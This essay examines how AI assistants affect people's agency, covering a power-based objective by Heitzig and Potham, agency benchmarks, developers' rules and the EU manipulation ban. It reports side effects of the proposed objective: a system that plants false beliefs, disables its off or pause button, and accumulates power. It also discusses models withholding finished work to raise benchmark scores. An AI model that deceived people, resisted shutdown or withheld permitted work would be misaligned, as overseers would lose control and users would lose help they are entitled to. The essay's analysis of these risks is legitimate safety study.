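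Suppose that Mara might want to be a programmer, a teacher or a nurse, with these invented probabilities of success:

| What the system does | Programmer | Teacher | Nurse | Power in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives her hints | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.77 |
| Writes all her code | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 | −0.03 |
| Secures her a programming career but closes the others | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The system chooses hints without needing information about whether Mara wants to program. Unlike the measure of agency that Mitelut and colleagues proposed, this measure doesn't require anyone to decide which goals are good for her. But it also scores the third row below the first, although a woman who has made up her mind might be delighted with the third.

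Heitzig and Potham combine each person's score so that a gain for one person can't make up for taking away another's last choice between two options. They also have the system maximise only "softly", which means it favours actions with higher scores but doesn't always choose the highest. This limits the damage if the formula has left out something important.

They tested the idea in a small simulated grid where a locked door blocked a person's way. In all five training runs, the system learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move aside, without knowing where the person wanted to go. Their analysis of other simple situations suggests that such a system would commit to behaving in certain ways, so that people could plan around it, and would ask for confirmation before irreversible actions. In one model, where people made errors 10% of the time, it asked twice before obeying.

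The researchers also report less welcome side effects:

- The system might give people false beliefs about how others will behave, if those beliefs led them to cooperate better.
- It would usually disable a button that destroyed it, because it could not help anyone afterwards. If it rated its own help highly enough, it might disable the pause button too.
- It might gain more power than the people it serves, for example by making discoveries that only it could understand.

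Heitzig and Potham are unsure whether all of these effects are undesirable, since each occurs only when it raises people's total power by this measure. The first two are hard to accept in a remedy for subversion, because a system that deceives people or stops them from switching it off has taken over decisions that they have strong reason to keep.

The system would still judge how well people can choose, even though it doesn't judge what they should want. It would offer fewer options to people it considered less rational, and would provide something they could use to harm themselves only if it judged that they wouldn't.

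Dependence needs a separate fix. If an assistant is always available and produces a working program 95% of the time, Mara's chance of getting one is 95% whether or not she can program, so losing the skill doesn't affect that goal. Heitzig and Potham suggest making the system assume that it might start acting at random or even against people. To see the effect with a simpler assumption, suppose the system expects to be unavailable 20% of the time, and that Mara alone would succeed 80% of the time if she had learned to program and 10% if she hadn't. Her overall chance is then 92% with the skill and 78% without it, so the system has a reason to teach her.

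No version of the measure covers Mara's wish to be someone who works things out, because they all count what she could achieve and leave out which of her desires she wants to act on.

### Tests of whether models support agency

Researchers have begun to test how far current assistants leave people in charge. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) defines human agency as the capacity to shape one's future willingly by acting in the world. It tested 25 models on six behaviours, with 500 simulated requests per behaviour. OpenAI's o3 scored the replies by deducting points for listed faults.

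| Behaviour | What the model had to do | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Ask clarifying questions | Ask for crucial missing information | 24.2% |
| Avoid value manipulation | Accept an unusual value, such as caring about palindromes | 42.1% |
| Correct misinformation | Point out a false claim without being asked | 39.6% |
| Defer important decisions | Leave a major life decision to the user | 39.2% |
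| Encourage learning | Guide the user without giving the answer | 33.5% |
| Maintain social boundaries | Decline to become, for example, a romantic partner | 33.0% |

The learning result is the most relevant to Mara and the hardest to excuse. The simulated users had asked for guidance without a direct answer, so nobody needed to guess their deeper goals. A typical reply still explained the whole method and then stated the answer. Claude 4.1 Opus scored highest at 62.0%, and GPT-5, the best OpenAI model, scored 42.9%.

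Several Claude 3.5 models scored around 90% for maintaining social boundaries, but the newer Claude 4 models scored between 12% and 24%. Anthropic's models supported agency most overall but did worst at accepting users' unusual values. A model that readily questions harmful requests may also question values that are unusual but harmless.

*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) provides more recent scores. Its tests include adapted versions of the six behaviours and let conversations run for up to six turns. On average, the ten models tested showed the desired behaviours for learning and skill development in 45.9% of conversations and avoided the undesirable ones in only 16.3%. For agency and purpose, the figures were 56.0% and 43.9%. These were among the lowest results in the benchmark.

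The table shows results for six of the ten models on psychological outcomes as a whole, which include creativity and mental health as well as learning and agency.

| Model | Showed desirable behaviour | Avoided undesirable behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 75.0% | 58.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 73.0% | 54.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 70.9% | 51.5% |
| Grok 4.6 | 70.3% | 56.4% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 69.0% | 41.0% |
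| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 59.4% | 23.6% |

The simulated users kept pushing for the undesirable behaviour and changed tactics when a model resisted, so these rates don't describe ordinary use. Most outside experts agreed with the automated judge in 83.3% of the cases they reviewed.

In one conversation, a simulated student with a deadline asked Claude Sonnet 5 for a thesis and outline. The model first asked for the student's own ideas, but under pressure it wrote the entire essay and called it "ready to paste in". It later refused to invent citations. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues treat this as a failure because the model did the student's thinking. That is reasonable for a psychology student's essay, but the benchmark applies the same standard whatever the student wants. A model could raise its score by withholding finished work from people who have good reason to ask for it.

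Sturgeon and colleagues warn developers not to use their scores as targets, and the same caution applies here. A better test would send identical requests from two people, one who has said she wants to learn and one who has said he only needs the result. A model would pass only if it helped her work out the answer and gave it to him directly. A model that always withheld the answer, or always gave it, would fail half the cases.

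### Developers' rules

In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic says it wants Claude to give weight to users' long-term flourishing and not to encourage excessive engagement or reliance. Acceptable reliance is the kind a person "would endorse on reflection". Anthropic's example is someone who asks for code and doesn't want to learn how to write it. The case is different if the person has said they want to improve. Anthropic wants Claude to be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, by adding something to the person's life.

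Anthropic also guards against paternalism. It counts it as a failure if Claude moralises needlessly, condescends, or gives a weaker version of a task without telling the user. So if Claude gives Mara hints instead of the program, it has to tell her that it is holding back. The constitution also treats it as a warning sign of manipulation if Claude would not be comfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, or if the person would be upset to learn about it.

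These rules clearly cover the case where Mara set a rule on Sunday. They also cover the case where Alice is soothed, if the model recognises what it is doing. They are weaker when Mara has never mentioned her aims, because Claude then has to infer them. They are also weaker when each reply is harmless but the replies together do harm, since a model that doesn't have access to last month's conversations can't detect the pattern.

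OpenAI's equivalent document, the Model Spec, tells a model not to flatter users or steer them in pursuit of its own agenda. In October 2025, OpenAI added a section on respecting users' real-world ties, which discourages behaviour that could contribute to isolation or emotional reliance. The section would discourage a chatbot from presenting itself as a better listener than the user's friends, but it doesn't address the slow loss of a skill.

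In one example in the Model Spec, a tutoring app's developer has told the model to give hints, and a student tells it to ignore that instruction and solve the problem. The model should keep giving hints because the developer's instructions outrank the student's. That would protect Mara in her college's tutoring program. In an ordinary chat, where no developer has set such a rule, her latest request would carry more weight.

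Both documents describe what the companies intend, and the benchmark results show how far behaviour can fall short of such intentions.

### The European ban on manipulation

The law sets a much higher threshold. Since February 2025, Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act has prohibited some manipulative AI systems, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The ban applies only when several conditions hold together:

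- The system uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
- Their aim or effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
- People therefore make a decision they would not otherwise have made.
- The decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

A companion app that threatened suicide whenever a user tried to leave, and so kept a vulnerable person from getting help, could plausibly meet all four conditions. A "one more thing" message that delays someone by a minute and a half would not, because the harm is too small. The Act's preamble recognises harm that builds up over time, so thousands of such messages might meet the conditions, but someone would have to show that the messages caused the harm.

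Because the article covers effects as well as aims, a company can't escape it merely by showing that it meant no harm. The wording is less clear about whether "purposefully" covers tactics that a model learned in training without anyone planning them. Alice's case depends on this question, because her assistant learned in training to soothe her. If her health suffered, the other conditions might well be met.

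The ban would not cover an assistant that gives Mara finished programs every night, because it hides nothing from her and she knows what she is asking for. To prohibit this, lawmakers would have to assume that students care more about learning than about finishing, and they would impose that assumption on everyone who sends the same request.
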